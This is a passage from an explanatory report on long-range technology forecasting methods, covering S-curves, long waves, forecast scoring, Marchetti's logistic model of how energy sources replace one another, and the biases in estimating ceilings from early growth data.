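# Long-range technology forecasting with S-curves, long economic waves and historical growth models, and its application to AI

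## Three kinds of curve and how a forecast is scored

Technology forecasting tries to predict when a technology will appear, how well it will perform and how quickly people will adopt it. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces organised forecasting to the years after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which fields of research would matter to its armed forces. Some forecasters claim to see decades ahead. Some of them fit S-curves, which start exponentially, are steepest at a midpoint and level off at a ceiling. Others look for long economic waves of about fifty years, and still others fit growth equations to centuries of population or output. Forecasters have now applied all three methods to artificial intelligence. How much to trust their forecasts depends on why earlier forecasts of the same kind were right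 or wrong.

All three are forms of extrapolation, which treats the future as a logical extension of the past. The National Research Council cautions that extrapolation becomes harder once the forces behind a trend change. The three methods differ in what they extend. An S-curve extends the shape of a trend, including a slowdown that has not happened yet. A long wave extends a recurring cycle, and a historical growth model extends the relation between how large something is and how fast it grows.

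### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Let x be the quantity of interest, x₀ its value at the start, g its growth rate at the start and t the time in years. Exponential growth follows

x(t) = x₀ · e^(gt)

An exponential curve has a constant percentage growth rate, so its doubling time is also constant. At 4% a year, a quantity doubles about every 17 years.

The logistic curve, the standard S-curve, adds a ceiling K:

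x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) · e^(−rt))

On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate at any moment is r · (1 − x/K). It is close to r while x is small, falls to half of r at the midpoint, where x is half the ceiling K, and approaches zero as x nears K.

In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises in proportion to the size already reached, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In its simplest form,

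x(t) = x₀ / (1 − gt)

The denominator shrinks to zero at t = 1/g, a date called the finite-time singularity. The equation gives an infinite value there, so it must have failed by then.

All three curves in the table start at 100 and initially grow at 4% a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000, so its r is about 4.4%.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
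| 5 | 122 | 122 | 125 |
| 10 | 148 | 149 | 167 |
| 20 | 213 | 223 | 500 |
| 24 | 244 | 261 | 2,500 |
| 25 | 252 | 272 | infinite |
| 50 | 506 | 739 | no meaning |
| 100 | 904 | 5,460 | no meaning |

After five years the three values are within 3% of one another, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. The hyperbola soon diverges, but the exponential and logistic curves are still only 5% apart after twenty years, even though only the logistic has a ceiling. The logistic curve reaches its midpoint in year 49, and by year 100 the exponential is six times as high. With a ceiling of 10,000, the first rows would have looked almost the same, so early data do not determine the ceiling.

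### Long waves and cliometric models

A Kondratiev wave, or long wave, is a proposed cycle of roughly 40 to 60 years in prices, investment or growth. It is named after Nikolai Kondratiev, a Soviet economist who described such swings in the 1920s. Later writers linked each upswing to a cluster of new technologies. A long-wave forecast doesn't require a ceiling and often doesn't predict a level. The forecaster dates the past turning points and adds a typical interval to predict when the next boom or slump is due. The difficulty is that two centuries of economic statistics cover only about four fifty-year waves, and a forecaster who lets the interval vary between 40 and 60 years can place the next turn anywhere in a twenty-year window.

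Cliometrics is the study of economic history using mathematics and statistics. This report uses "cliometric model" more narrowly, to mean a mathematical model of growth fitted to centuries or millennia of economic or population data. Such models are often hyperbolic because, over long stretches of the past, the human population's percentage growth rate rose as the population grew. There are no direct counts for the remote past, so modellers rely on other scholars' reconstructions, and any errors in those carry over into the forecast.

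### Performance, cost, adoption and output

Forecasts often fail to distinguish between four quantities that a curve can plot. For AI, a benchmark score measures performance, the price of running a model measures cost, the share of firms that use one measures adoption, and gross domestic product measures the output of the whole economy. An S-curve in one of these quantities does not determine how the others will change. For example, a technology can keep spreading after it stops improving, or keep improving after everyone has adopted it.

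Performance is the hardest to define. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) point out in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* that no single number captures it, since a computer has speed, storage, size and price. They settle for the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, but admit that the unit itself changes, since a transistor in a modern chip does a different job from an early discrete transistor. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) exclude studies of adoption from *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, their review of trend extrapolation, because they consider adoption separate from technical advance. But several of the studies they include forecast the number of patents, which is not one of the four quantities and is at best a proxy for the first.

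Two rules dominate cost forecasting. Moore's law, in its general form, holds that cost falls exponentially with time. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production q, or c = B · q^(−w). This ties cost to adoption, because somebody has to buy the units. Nagy and colleagues found that the two rules forecast almost equally well, and explain why with an argument by the economist Devendra Sahal. If production grows exponentially at rate h and cost falls exponentially at rate m, then Wright's law follows with w = m/h. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one rule makes a large error, the other usually makes one in the same direction, so agreement between them is only weak confirmation of a forecast.

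Forecasting when a technology will reach a given cost also requires a forecast of its adoption. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of space launch, uses Wright's law to project that the cost of lifting a kilogram to orbit will drop from about $3,800 to $1,600 at the end of this decade and $300 in 2040. The central projection assumes that the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year, the average of 2010 to 2025. If demand for launches falls short, costs will drop more slowly than projected, even if Wright's law holds.

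Costs do not always fall, either. Nuclear power and solar cells both came into practical use in the late 1950s. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) puts the price of a watt of solar capacity at about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Over much the same period, the cost of nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled. The price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years.

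### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it specifies something measurable and a date. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives good and bad examples. A 1980 forecast put the world's population at 6.35 billion in 2000, which anyone can check. A 1964 forecast had "reliable weather forecasts" coming into use between 1972 and 1988, which can't be scored without deciding how often a weather forecast must be right to count as reliable.

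A forecasting curve must also be tested on data that the forecaster did not use. In-sample fit is how closely a curve matches the data used to fit it, and a formula with enough adjustable constants can match almost anything. An out-of-sample test checks the fitted curve against other data, usually from a later period. One of the six formulas that Nagy and colleagues compared, which merged Moore's and Wright's laws, fitted the past well but gave such large and erratic errors on unseen years that they dropped it from the comparison. Out-of-sample tests are less common than they should be. Tsai and colleagues read 327 papers in full and kept 25, requiring each to describe its method clearly, state its data source, and check its results against data held back from the fit.

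Testing a long-range forecast on new data can take twenty years, so researchers use hindcasting instead. Farmer and Lafond start at a past date, fit a trend to the five most recent yearly changes in a technology's cost, forecast every later year on record, and compare the forecasts with the actual costs. They then move the date forward and repeat, producing 8,212 forecasts for 53 technologies. They began with 66 technologies but dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, whose costs had shown no statistically significant fall. They judged this on the full history, which no forecaster at the time could have seen. The results therefore show how costs change in technologies that improve steadily, but can't be used to predict whether a young technology will get cheaper, as solar cells did, or fail to, as nuclear power did.

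A forecast's score also needs a baseline for comparison, because easy questions produce good scores. The usual baseline is a naive forecast, such as "nothing will change" or "the present trend will continue". *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the probability that particular borders would change. The researchers scored the answers in 2022 with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 90% forecast therefore scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.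 Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Five of the 42 nuclear questions resolved "yes" within 25 years, so answering "no" to all of them would have scored 0.12. That is much better than 0.25 but requires no knowledge of the subject. Specialists in nuclear proliferation comfortably beat this naive forecast at 10 and 25 years. They also beat non-specialists, averaging 0.034 across all horizons against 0.057. On border questions, specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for non-specialists.

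Finally there is calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual frequency. Events to which a forecaster gives 20% should happen about one time in five, and a 90% range should contain the outcome nine times in ten. Calibration alone proves little, since a forecaster who gives the long-run average for every country is perfectly calibrated and cannot tell Pakistan from Iceland. But a long-range forecast without an honest range is close to useless, and the honest range is usually wider than people expect. In the simplest version of Farmer and Lafond's model, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost, measured against the technology's usual yearly noise, is

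(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of past yearly changes in the fit and τ the number of years ahead. The term τ arises because random shocks pile up. The term τ²/m arises because the forecaster has estimated the trend slightly wrongly and the mistake compounds. With m = 5 the formula gives 2.4 for one year ahead and 200 for twenty, so the typical error grows about ninefold. Forecasters who build their ranges from the in-sample scatter around the fitted line miss part of this, and Farmer and Lafond cite several studies that found such ranges too narrow.

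For example, Nagy and colleagues used data to 2009 to project that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the 2030 range is more than 27 times the bottom. They add that these ranges are expected errors, not confidence limits, so we can't say what share of outcomes should fall within them. Farmer and Lafond give a probability, which can be scored more strictly. They estimate a roughly 5% chance that solar modules will cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

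### Why the record beyond twenty years is thin

Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, and concluded that he could learn little from the historical record. Some forecasts were too vague to score. Some precise ones had no reliable figures to check them against, because the statistics a forecaster has in mind may no longer exist on the due date. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, without which it is hard to judge someone who is right half the time, since that is a good result if they claimed 50% confidence and a poor one if they claimed 90%. Most exercises included no naive forecast for comparison, so nobody could tell how hard the questions had been.

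Open Philanthropy also funded *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could establish the outcome of 435. Of those with horizons above twenty years, 36% succeeded, compared with 34% at ten years. A forecast counted as a success if the event fell within 30% of the forecast interval on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast had to land within three years and a thirty-year forecast within nine. Because longer forecasts had wider margins, the similar success rates don't show that accuracy holds steady as the horizon grows. Quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48% of the time and expert opinion 16%, but this comparison is also flawed because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single report, which the RAND Corporation published in 1964.

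Open Philanthropy itself warns against drawing major conclusions from the study, partly because the study treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen. When a quantity grows slowly, a small error in its predicted level then counts as an error of many years.

Selective memory distorts the record of past forecasts. Muehlhauser observes that people who believe in long-range forecasting list the old forecasts that now look prescient, while sceptics list the embarrassing ones. Forecasters also revise their predictions without admitting error. *People make bad forecasts, then they move on* (2020) describes how the economist Paul Samuelson's textbook projected in 1961 that Soviet output would catch up with American output. Later editions kept the analysis but moved the date, which by 1980 was between 2002 and 2012, and didn't acknowledge that the earlier dates had failed.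 The remedy is to publish dated predictions and score them as the dates pass, which takes decades. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel on 1 January 2018, with dates running to 2050. In *predictions scorecard*, Brooks (2019) gives the first of his planned annual reviews and leaves the original text unchanged, including its typing errors. Few forecasters do this. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the forecasters behind even the most prominent long-range studies had never gone back to check their predictions.

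The last thing missing is a large number of independent cases, which careful record-keeping cannot supply. The five nuclear successes in Tetlock and colleagues' data concern only three countries, two of which appeared in both rounds of questions, and Pakistan's tests followed India's within the same year. The forecasts that Mullins counted come from a handful of teams, many of which wrote about the year 2000, so one misjudged oil price or birth rate could make dozens of forecasts wrong. Even the cost series that Farmer and Lafond collected are often only 15 or 20 years long, and the two researchers stop their main test at a horizon of 20 years because so few series extend further.

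## Marchetti's forecast of the world's energy sources

In the 1970s Cesare Marchetti, an Italian physicist at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, used S-curves to forecast which fuels would supply the world for the next hundred years. On his chart, wood gives way to coal, coal to oil, oil to natural gas, and gas to nuclear and solar power. The historians Gross and Needham (2026), in *Toward a New Energy History*, call the chart one of the most iconic pictures in energy history. Few long-range forecasts are as easy to score, because energy shares are measurable, about half a century has passed, and Marchetti knew in advance that the ceiling for any fuel was 100% of the market.

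### The Fisher-Pry model

Marchetti took his equation from two researchers at General Electric. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, described what happens when a new product competes with an old one for the same market. Let f be the new product's share. They assumed that its percentage growth rate is proportional to the share the old product still holds:

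(1/f) · df/dt = k(1 − f)

The solution is a logistic curve with its ceiling at 100%:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = k(t − t₀)

Here t₀ is the midpoint and k sets the speed. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the share, and plotting it against time turns the S-curve into a straight line. Two points are enough to draw the line, which the forecaster then extends.

If a share takes 100 years to go from 10% to 90%, its log-odds rise from −2.20 to +2.20, so k is 4.39/100, or about 0.044 a year. At that rate, a product with 10% of the market today will have log-odds of −2.20 + 30 × 0.044 = −0.88 in 30 years, a share of about 29%. It will reach half the market in 50 years.

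Fisher and Pry assumed that once a substitution has gone as far as a few percent, it will run to completion with the same k. Their equation fitted their examples well, including new ways of making steel, turpentine and paint. In cases like these, the two products do the same job and the newer one is better for most buyers. The forecasting consultant Vanston, in *Better Forecasts, Better Plans, Better Results*, describes the method as a way to project the adoption of a "superior new technology". It is much less obvious that gas is superior to coal for every country and every use.

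### Five fuels in one market

Marchetti (1975), in *Primary Energy Substitution Models*, started from what he called an iconoclastic hypothesis, that fuels compete for a market just as brands of soap do. The difficulty was that Fisher and Pry's equation handles two competitors, and the energy market usually had three or four. If every rising fuel follows its own logistic curve, the shares soon add up to more than 100%. Marchetti's solution was a rule he called "first in - first out". He and his IIASA colleague Nebojsa Nakicenovic gave the full version four years later. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, proceed as follows:

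1. They list the fuels in order of arrival and fit a straight line to the log-odds of each fuel's past share.
2. They pick out the oldest fuel that is still gaining share and call it the saturating one. It gets whatever the other fuels leave, so the total is always 100%.
3. As newer fuels grow, this remainder stops rising and then shrinks. When the curvature of its log-odds is smallest relative to their slope, the path is close to a straight line again. From then on the fuel declines logistically at the rate it has reached.
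4. The next-oldest fuel becomes the saturating one, and the procedure repeats.

Under this rule, competition affects only the saturating fuel. A fuel already in decline keeps declining at its own fixed rate, whatever happens to the others. Marchetti and Nakicenovic tested what would happen if nuclear power reached 10% of world energy in 2000 instead of 6%. Gas lost a good deal, oil a little, and coal nothing. They found this refreshing after so much argument about nuclear power displacing coal. But the result for coal follows from their own assumption, so no data could have produced a different one. For the same reason, the model cannot represent a recovery of coal.

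The model also can't predict when a new fuel will appear, so the forecaster has to add it by hand. Marchetti showed in 1975 that without nuclear power or another new source, the equations lead to the United States running entirely on natural gas, which he called absurd. He later used long waves to explain when new energy sources arrive.

### How well the curves fitted the past

The world data covered wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power from 1860 to 1974, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic thought the fit looked perfect. A new fuel took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the world market, which corresponds to a k of about 0.046. Wars, depressions and price swings pushed the shares off their curves only temporarily. "It is as though the system had a schedule, a will, and a clock," they wrote. They later produced about 300 examples from 60 data sets, covering single countries, groups of countries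 and the electricity industry, and reported a consistently good fit.

They also ran an out-of-sample test, fitting the curves only to data from 1900 to 1920 and comparing the results with the next fifty years. The largest error was for natural gas, which had only 2% of the market in 1920, and it reached about 7 percentage points by the end. Marchetti had earlier used American data from the 1930s to calculate oil's share of US energy up to 1970, and reported errors below 1%.

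These results are impressive for a model with two constants per fuel, but they are weaker evidence than a real forecast because the two men already knew how the century had gone when they wrote the rules. They took the rules for handling more than two competitors from "a few cases" and then applied them to the rest, and they could not have learned from the 1900–1920 data when saturation ends. They also had some freedom in choosing which points to fit, because somebody has to decide when a fuel's lasting growth rate begins. New fuels often grow unusually fast at first, while outside money supports them, and slow down at around 2 or 3% of the market, but gas sometimes kept up its early pace until 10%.

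Marchetti and Nakicenovic drew their charts on a log-odds scale, which also makes some errors look small. The distance between 30% and 50% on this scale is only about half the distance between 1% and 5%. They warned readers about this.

Marchetti wasn't much interested in why the curves worked. When colleagues said he should explain them before using them, he replied that "laws work or don't work" and that passing tests was the only reason to accept one. That position is reasonable as long as the law keeps working, but without an explanation, nobody could say which conditions had to stay the same for the next fifty years to resemble the last hundred.

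### The projections and the outcome

Marchetti and Nakicenovic listed three predictions that contradicted most forecasts of the time. Coal would disappear fairly quickly as a primary energy source. Natural gas would play a large part for the next fifty years, and in the world projection it would become the leading fuel. Solar, geothermal and fusion energy would play a negligible part over the same period, because new sources take so long to grow. Some national projections were bolder. Oil would virtually vanish from West Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium by 2000, and they wondered what cars would run on.

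They considered nuclear power the weakest part of their forecast, since it had only just reached 1% of the market and they could not yet measure its growth rate. Official construction plans implied that it would supply 5 to 10% of world energy by 1990. They deliberately assumed slower growth, to 6% in 2000.

The 1979 report presents the projections mainly as curves, with few numbers, so the table below gives approximate recalculations. They start from the 1973 shares in the data that Nakicenovic supplied with the computer program in *Software Package for the Logistic Substitution Model* (1979). Coal falls and gas rises at the worldwide rate of 0.046 a year, nuclear power follows the line through 1% in 1970 and 6% in 2000, and oil gets the remainder. Marchetti and Nakicenovic fitted a separate rate to each fuel, so their curves may differ from these figures by several percentage points, especially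 for oil, because any errors in the other shares also affect the remainder.

| Source | Actual, 1973 | Model, 2000 | Model, 2025 | Actual, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 33% | 12% | 4% | 28% |
| Oil | 45% | 33% | 73% together with gas | 33% |
| Natural gas | 21% | 48% | 73% together with oil | 25% |
| Nuclear power | 1% | 6% | 23% | 5% |
| Hydropower | left out | left out | left out | 3% |
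| Other renewables | left out | left out | left out | 6% |

For 2025, the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) gives a total of just over 600 exajoules, 86% of it from fossil fuels. The amounts for each fuel come from DB2 (2026), a forum user who copied them from the same review, and they give the same 86%. The comparison is inexact because the 1973 figures omit wood and hydropower, although Marchetti and Nakicenovic found that leaving out wood changed their curves by only a few points. The 2025 figures also count all the energy in a fuel, including what escapes as heat. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (2026) criticises this method for inflating the fossil share. These differences are far too small to explain the gap for coal.

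The forecast had gone wrong by 2000. Devezas et al. (2008) plotted actual energy use on Marchetti's 1977 chart and found an "astonishing deviation", and many of the shares were roughly flat from the mid-1980s. Oil's share was still about 37% at the end of the century. Gas grew, but its share in 2008 was half what forecasters had expected, according to Penn State's *Energy Transitions*, a course page that draws on the work of the energy scholar Vaclav Smil.

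The forecast of nuclear power's share in 2000 was about right, but the curve behind it was wrong. According to Carbon Brief, fossil fuels had fallen to 91% of world energy by 1986, and other sources gained little more ground until the past decade. If hydropower supplied about 3% then, as it does now, nuclear power must have supplied roughly 6%. Its share had reached that level early and then levelled off, whereas on the curve it was still accelerating towards 23% in 2025. Checking the forecast only against the year 2000 would have missed this error.

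A naive forecast in 1973 that no share would ever change would have missed oil's share in 2025 by about 12 percentage points and each of the other three by 4 or 5. The logistic model misses coal's share by more than 20 points and nuclear power's by 18. Its prediction about new sources was more accurate. Renewables other than hydropower had only 6% of the market in 2025, and that figure includes wind and biofuels as well as solar.

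### Why the shares stopped following the curves

Marchetti's largest error was for coal, mainly because of Asia. In Center for Jobs' profile *Meet Vaclav Smil*, Smil says that the world's dependence on fossil fuels increased after 2000, and the profile names China's demand for coal as a key factor. China is the world's largest coal producer, and the Energy Institute reports that its output has risen by 82% in twenty years. China has large coal deposits and little oil and gas of its own, so coal had not become obsolete there. Fitting a single worldwide curve to coal means treating Chinese power stations as late followers of British ones, although they faced different prices and supplies.

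Substitution can also reverse. American coal consumption rose by 10% in 2025 because gas prices had risen by half and power companies switched from gas back to coal. Power companies can switch back more easily than steelmakers can return to an older furnace, because many of them keep both coal and gas plants and choose between them by price.

Nuclear power stalled for political as well as commercial reasons, and Carbon Brief dates the end of its growth to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had argued that politics made little difference, since energy sources had replaced one another smoothly for a century despite frequent, drastic changes in political mood. Their argument was true of coal, oil and gas but was a poor guide to nuclear power, because the nuclear industry can't build anything without a government licence.

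They made a similar argument about the oil crisis of 1973, when exporting countries took control of prices. Earlier price changes hadn't altered the rates of substitution, so they expected that this one wouldn't either. But the Energy Institute's figures show a lasting break in the growth of world oil consumption. It grew by 7.8% a year before 1973 and by 2.2% a year from then until 1979. It then fell, and took ten years to regain its 1979 level. Importing countries began to choose fuels partly for security, and they still do. Europe, for example, used 23% less gas in 2025 than at its peak in 2005.

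Finally, the whole market kept growing. The 1973 data, converted to exajoules, give about 73 of coal, 100 of oil and 47 of gas, compared with 166, 201 and 151 in 2025. Coal and oil lost share over those 52 years, but consumption of each at least doubled. In 2025 alone, use of every source increased, by amounts ranging from 0.1 exajoules for hydropower to 3.3 for renewables, according to DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). The chart shows firewood and other traditional biomass leaving the market, but even their use has not declined in absolute terms, as the historian Tooze observes in *The trouble with transitioning*.

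A forecast of market shares can be right even if total energy use grows. Marchetti expected energy use to keep growing at its long-run rate of 2% a year, which was close to what happened, and he wrote that a fuel could be losing its place in the market without any fall in production. But growth weakens the competition that the equation assumes. A new fuel can expand in a market of fixed size only if existing mines or power stations close, whereas in a growing market they can keep running, and their owners can build more, while the new fuel meets part of the extra demand.

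### Smil's criticism and the defence

Devezas et al. quote Smil, who they say was probably among the first researchers to argue that Marchetti was wrong to think nobody could influence the system. In Smil's view, the period in which fuels replaced one another ended in 1973, and one of "largely stable energy shares" began. He doesn't dispute that energy transitions are slow. According to the Penn State page's summary of his history, oil took about fifty years from its first commercial production to reach 10% of the market and another thirty to reach 25%. At Marchetti's worldwide rate, going from 10% to 25% would take 24 years, so the two men largely agree about the pace up to 1970 but disagree about whether the rate was a law or a description of one century.

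Energy Skeptic's *A transition from fossil fuels to renewables could take a century* reprints an article in which Smil recalls other forecasts from the same period. Promoters of nuclear power promised that fission would supply all American electricity by 2000, and enthusiasts for small-scale renewables expected them to supply 30 to 50% of the country's energy in the following decade. Next to these, 6% of world energy from nuclear power was a sober estimate. By extrapolating past rates, Marchetti and Nakicenovic avoided the enthusiasm for new technologies, but they became too confident that old ones would decline.

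The usual defence is that the departures are temporary. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had seen the shares return to their curves after two world wars and the Depression, and supporters of the logistic model expected the same after later deviations. Nobody can test this claim without a date for the return, and it has become harder to believe as the gap has widened. Coal's share in 2025 was about what the curve predicted for the late 1970s, so even if coal resumed its old rate of decline now, it would remain nearly half a century behind the forecast. In *Technology substitution in the energy market*, Terneus Escudero, Coppola and Marschoff re-examined the logistic approach with data from different countries and found that data from recent decades deviate more from the theory than data from earlier ones.

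Another defence, that the curves were never meant as forecasts, is only partly right. A caption in the 1975 paper says that the figures only illustrate the method and have no predictive value, and the 1979 report calls its projections exploratory. But in 1975 Marchetti also concluded from the same curves that the world had to "go nuclear or bust", and the preface of the 1979 report claims great predictive power for the model.

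The forecast went wrong because it assumed a fixed rate, k, for each source. Most users of S-curves also have to guess the ceiling, but here it was 100% by definition. Between 1973 and 2025, coal's log-odds fell at about a tenth of the rate that had held for the previous century, and nuclear power's stopped rising. Marchetti and Nakicenovic assumed a fixed rate for new sources too, and gave their solar-or-fusion source the same slow rate as nuclear power. In 2025, solar output grew by 30% and total energy supply by 1.7%, which corresponds to a k of about 0.25 for solar, more than five times the worldwide rate they had measured.

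## How well S-curves predict their own ceilings

Unlike Marchetti, few users of S-curves know the ceiling in advance. The number of solar panels or electric cars can't keep growing forever, but nobody knows where it will stop, so forecasters have to estimate the ceiling from the growth so far. They usually have only the early part of the curve, because few people need a forecast for a technology that has nearly finished spreading.

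### Why early data leave the ceiling open

In terms of its ceiling L, its midpoint t₀ and its early growth rate k, the logistic curve is

x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Well before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1. Dropping the 1 leaves

x(t) ≈ L · e^(k(t − t₀)) = (L · e^(−kt₀)) · e^(kt)

Early on, a logistic S-curve is approximately Le^(−kt₀) · e^(kt), where L is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and k is the growth rate. Early data can determine k and the product Le^(−kt₀), but not L and t₀ separately. A ceiling ten times as high, with a midpoint ln(10)/k years later, gives the same product.

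If k is 0.3, which means early growth of about 35% a year, then ln(10)/k is 7.7 years. The table compares a curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint in year 20 to one with a ceiling of 10,000 and a midpoint in year 27.7.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.47 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 47.4 | 49.5 |
| 15 | 182 | 218 |
| 20 | 500 | 909 |
| 30 | 953 | 6,676 |

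The two curves stay within 5% of each other for ten years. They are 20% apart by year 15, and by year 30 one is seven times as high as the other. A forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate, k, and can bring the curves even closer over the first ten years by giving the higher one a slightly lower k.

With perfect measurements, three points would be enough to fix all three constants. But this depends on knowing that the curve is logistic, as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. They write the growth of any S-curve as

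dx/dt = k · H(x) · x

where H is a damping function that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. On a logistic curve, H falls in a straight line from the beginning, so even the earliest data contain a faint trace of the ceiling. In another of their examples, H stays at exactly 1 until x reaches half the ceiling and only then starts to fall. Growth is purely exponential up to the halfway mark, and an infinite number of perfect measurements below it would not reveal where the ceiling is.

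They also give a more realistic example, a simulated epidemic in a population split into groups of 10% and 90% that differ in immunity and incubation period. Two settings of these constants produce the same number of cases for 18 days and then very different epidemics. New products may spread similarly, first among enthusiasts and later among everyone else. If the two groups behave differently, sales to enthusiasts don't indicate how many other people will buy. A logistic curve fitted to those early sales will still have a ceiling, but the choice of formula will determine its height.

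### Fits made before the midpoint

In another simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues refitted a logistic curve each time more data arrived. Before the real midpoint, the fits tended to place the midpoint close to the date of the forecast. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so such a fit puts the ceiling at about twice the current level, regardless of how much growth remains.

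Published forecasts have erred in the same direction, predicting peaks too early or totals too low. A peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 used a logistic model to predict that the COVID-19 pandemic would peak in late October, with a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections. By September 2021 the total was at least ten times as high. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak since then, while production kept rising. Sandberg and colleagues chose these cases as examples of failure, so the cases don't show how often such fits fail. Some of the oil forecasts also didn't come from fitting an S-curve directly.

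Wagenvoort (2026) measured the bias more systematically in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis. The thesis uses 10,000 simulated histories for each stage of growth, each with 50 yearly observations, a known ceiling and modest random noise. When the observations ended at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 40% of its true value, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 20% and 55%. The median fit put the midpoint seven years ahead instead of ten. The bias lasted until the data covered 30 to 40% of the climb to the ceiling.

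These results come from a fitting method that matched the way Wagenvoort had generated the noise, and a real forecaster can't count on such a match. With non-linear least squares, a standard method that didn't match the noise, the median estimate was somewhat better, at 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of the estimates ran from a fifth of the true ceiling to twenty times as much. With the matching method, estimates of the early growth rate were about right at every stage. Early data are therefore good evidence of a technology's growth rate but not of its ceiling.

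Because the bias has a known direction, forecasters can try to correct for it. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating any ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth meets strong resistance early. They also pass on the forecaster Theodore Modis's advice to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keep the fit with the highest ceiling. Both rules move the estimate in the right direction, but by an arbitrary amount.

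Wagenvoort's correction is more exact. Wagenvoort simulates new histories from the estimated growth rate and noise, measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short of the true ones, and scales up the original estimate to offset the shortfall. In tests on simulated data, this brought the median estimate at 5% very close to the true ceiling, and the middle half of estimates fell between 60% and 125% of it. The method works only if growth is logistic and the noise has the assumed form. For solar power, the corrected curve rises from 1,852 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 to 9,035 in 2030. Wagenvoort offers this forecast as an illustration of the method, but it is specific enough to check in a few years.

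One rule of thumb is that fits become reliable once growth has passed a third of the ceiling. The rule agrees well with Wagenvoort's simulations but is hard to use, because a forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can't tell when growth has passed a third of it. Sandberg and colleagues found the rule in a paper on COVID-19 that badly underestimated the ceilings.

Their main recommendation is to bring in outside knowledge, and they tested how much knowing the growth rate helps. They drew five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they already knew it. However, the standard deviation of the estimates was larger with a known growth rate, at 0.19 compared with 0.14. If these figures describe the spread between runs,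 a single estimate would have been about equally far off in both cases. The test was also easy, because they assumed before looking at the data that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The middle of that range is 1, so a method that learned nothing from the data would have given the right answer.

### When S-curves overshoot

Early fits don't always come out too low. In *Beyond S-curves*, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) fitted S-curves to the number of papers uploaded each month to arXiv, a public archive, in 148 fields. They used either the first third or the first two-thirds of each field's history and forecast the next three years. As a baseline, they used a simple version of ARIMA, a standard statistical method, that predicts each month from the previous month's value and error. The median error was 36% for the S-curves and 38% for the baseline.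 But the mean error was 985% for the S-curves and 50% for the baseline, because a few of the S-curve forecasts had very large errors.

The wild forecasts came from fields where uploads had barely grown. Every S-curve contains a growth spurt, and if the data don't contain one, the fitting program can start it at the end of the record, where it barely worsens the fit to the existing data. The forecast then shows a surge in research that never happened. In a small set of fields that the researchers had held back for testing, forecasts made from the first third of the data had a mean error of 5,876% for S-curves and 60% for ARIMA.

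Glavackij and colleagues conclude that forecasters should prefer ARIMA. This is sound advice for young fields, because nobody can tell beforehand which S-curves will produce extremely large errors. For established fields in the same small test set, S-curves had a lower mean percentage error than ARIMA (35% compared with 50%). The study is limited as evidence about ceilings, because it counts papers instead of measuring performance or adoption, and three years is too short to find out where a curve levels off.

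The overshoots are compatible with the low ceilings in the simulations. When a technology is already growing fast, the data give a good estimate of k, but the fitted curve tends to level off too early, which makes the ceiling too low. When no growth is visible yet, even k is unknown, and the fitted ceiling can take almost any value, including one that is too high.

### Solar power and trends without a ceiling

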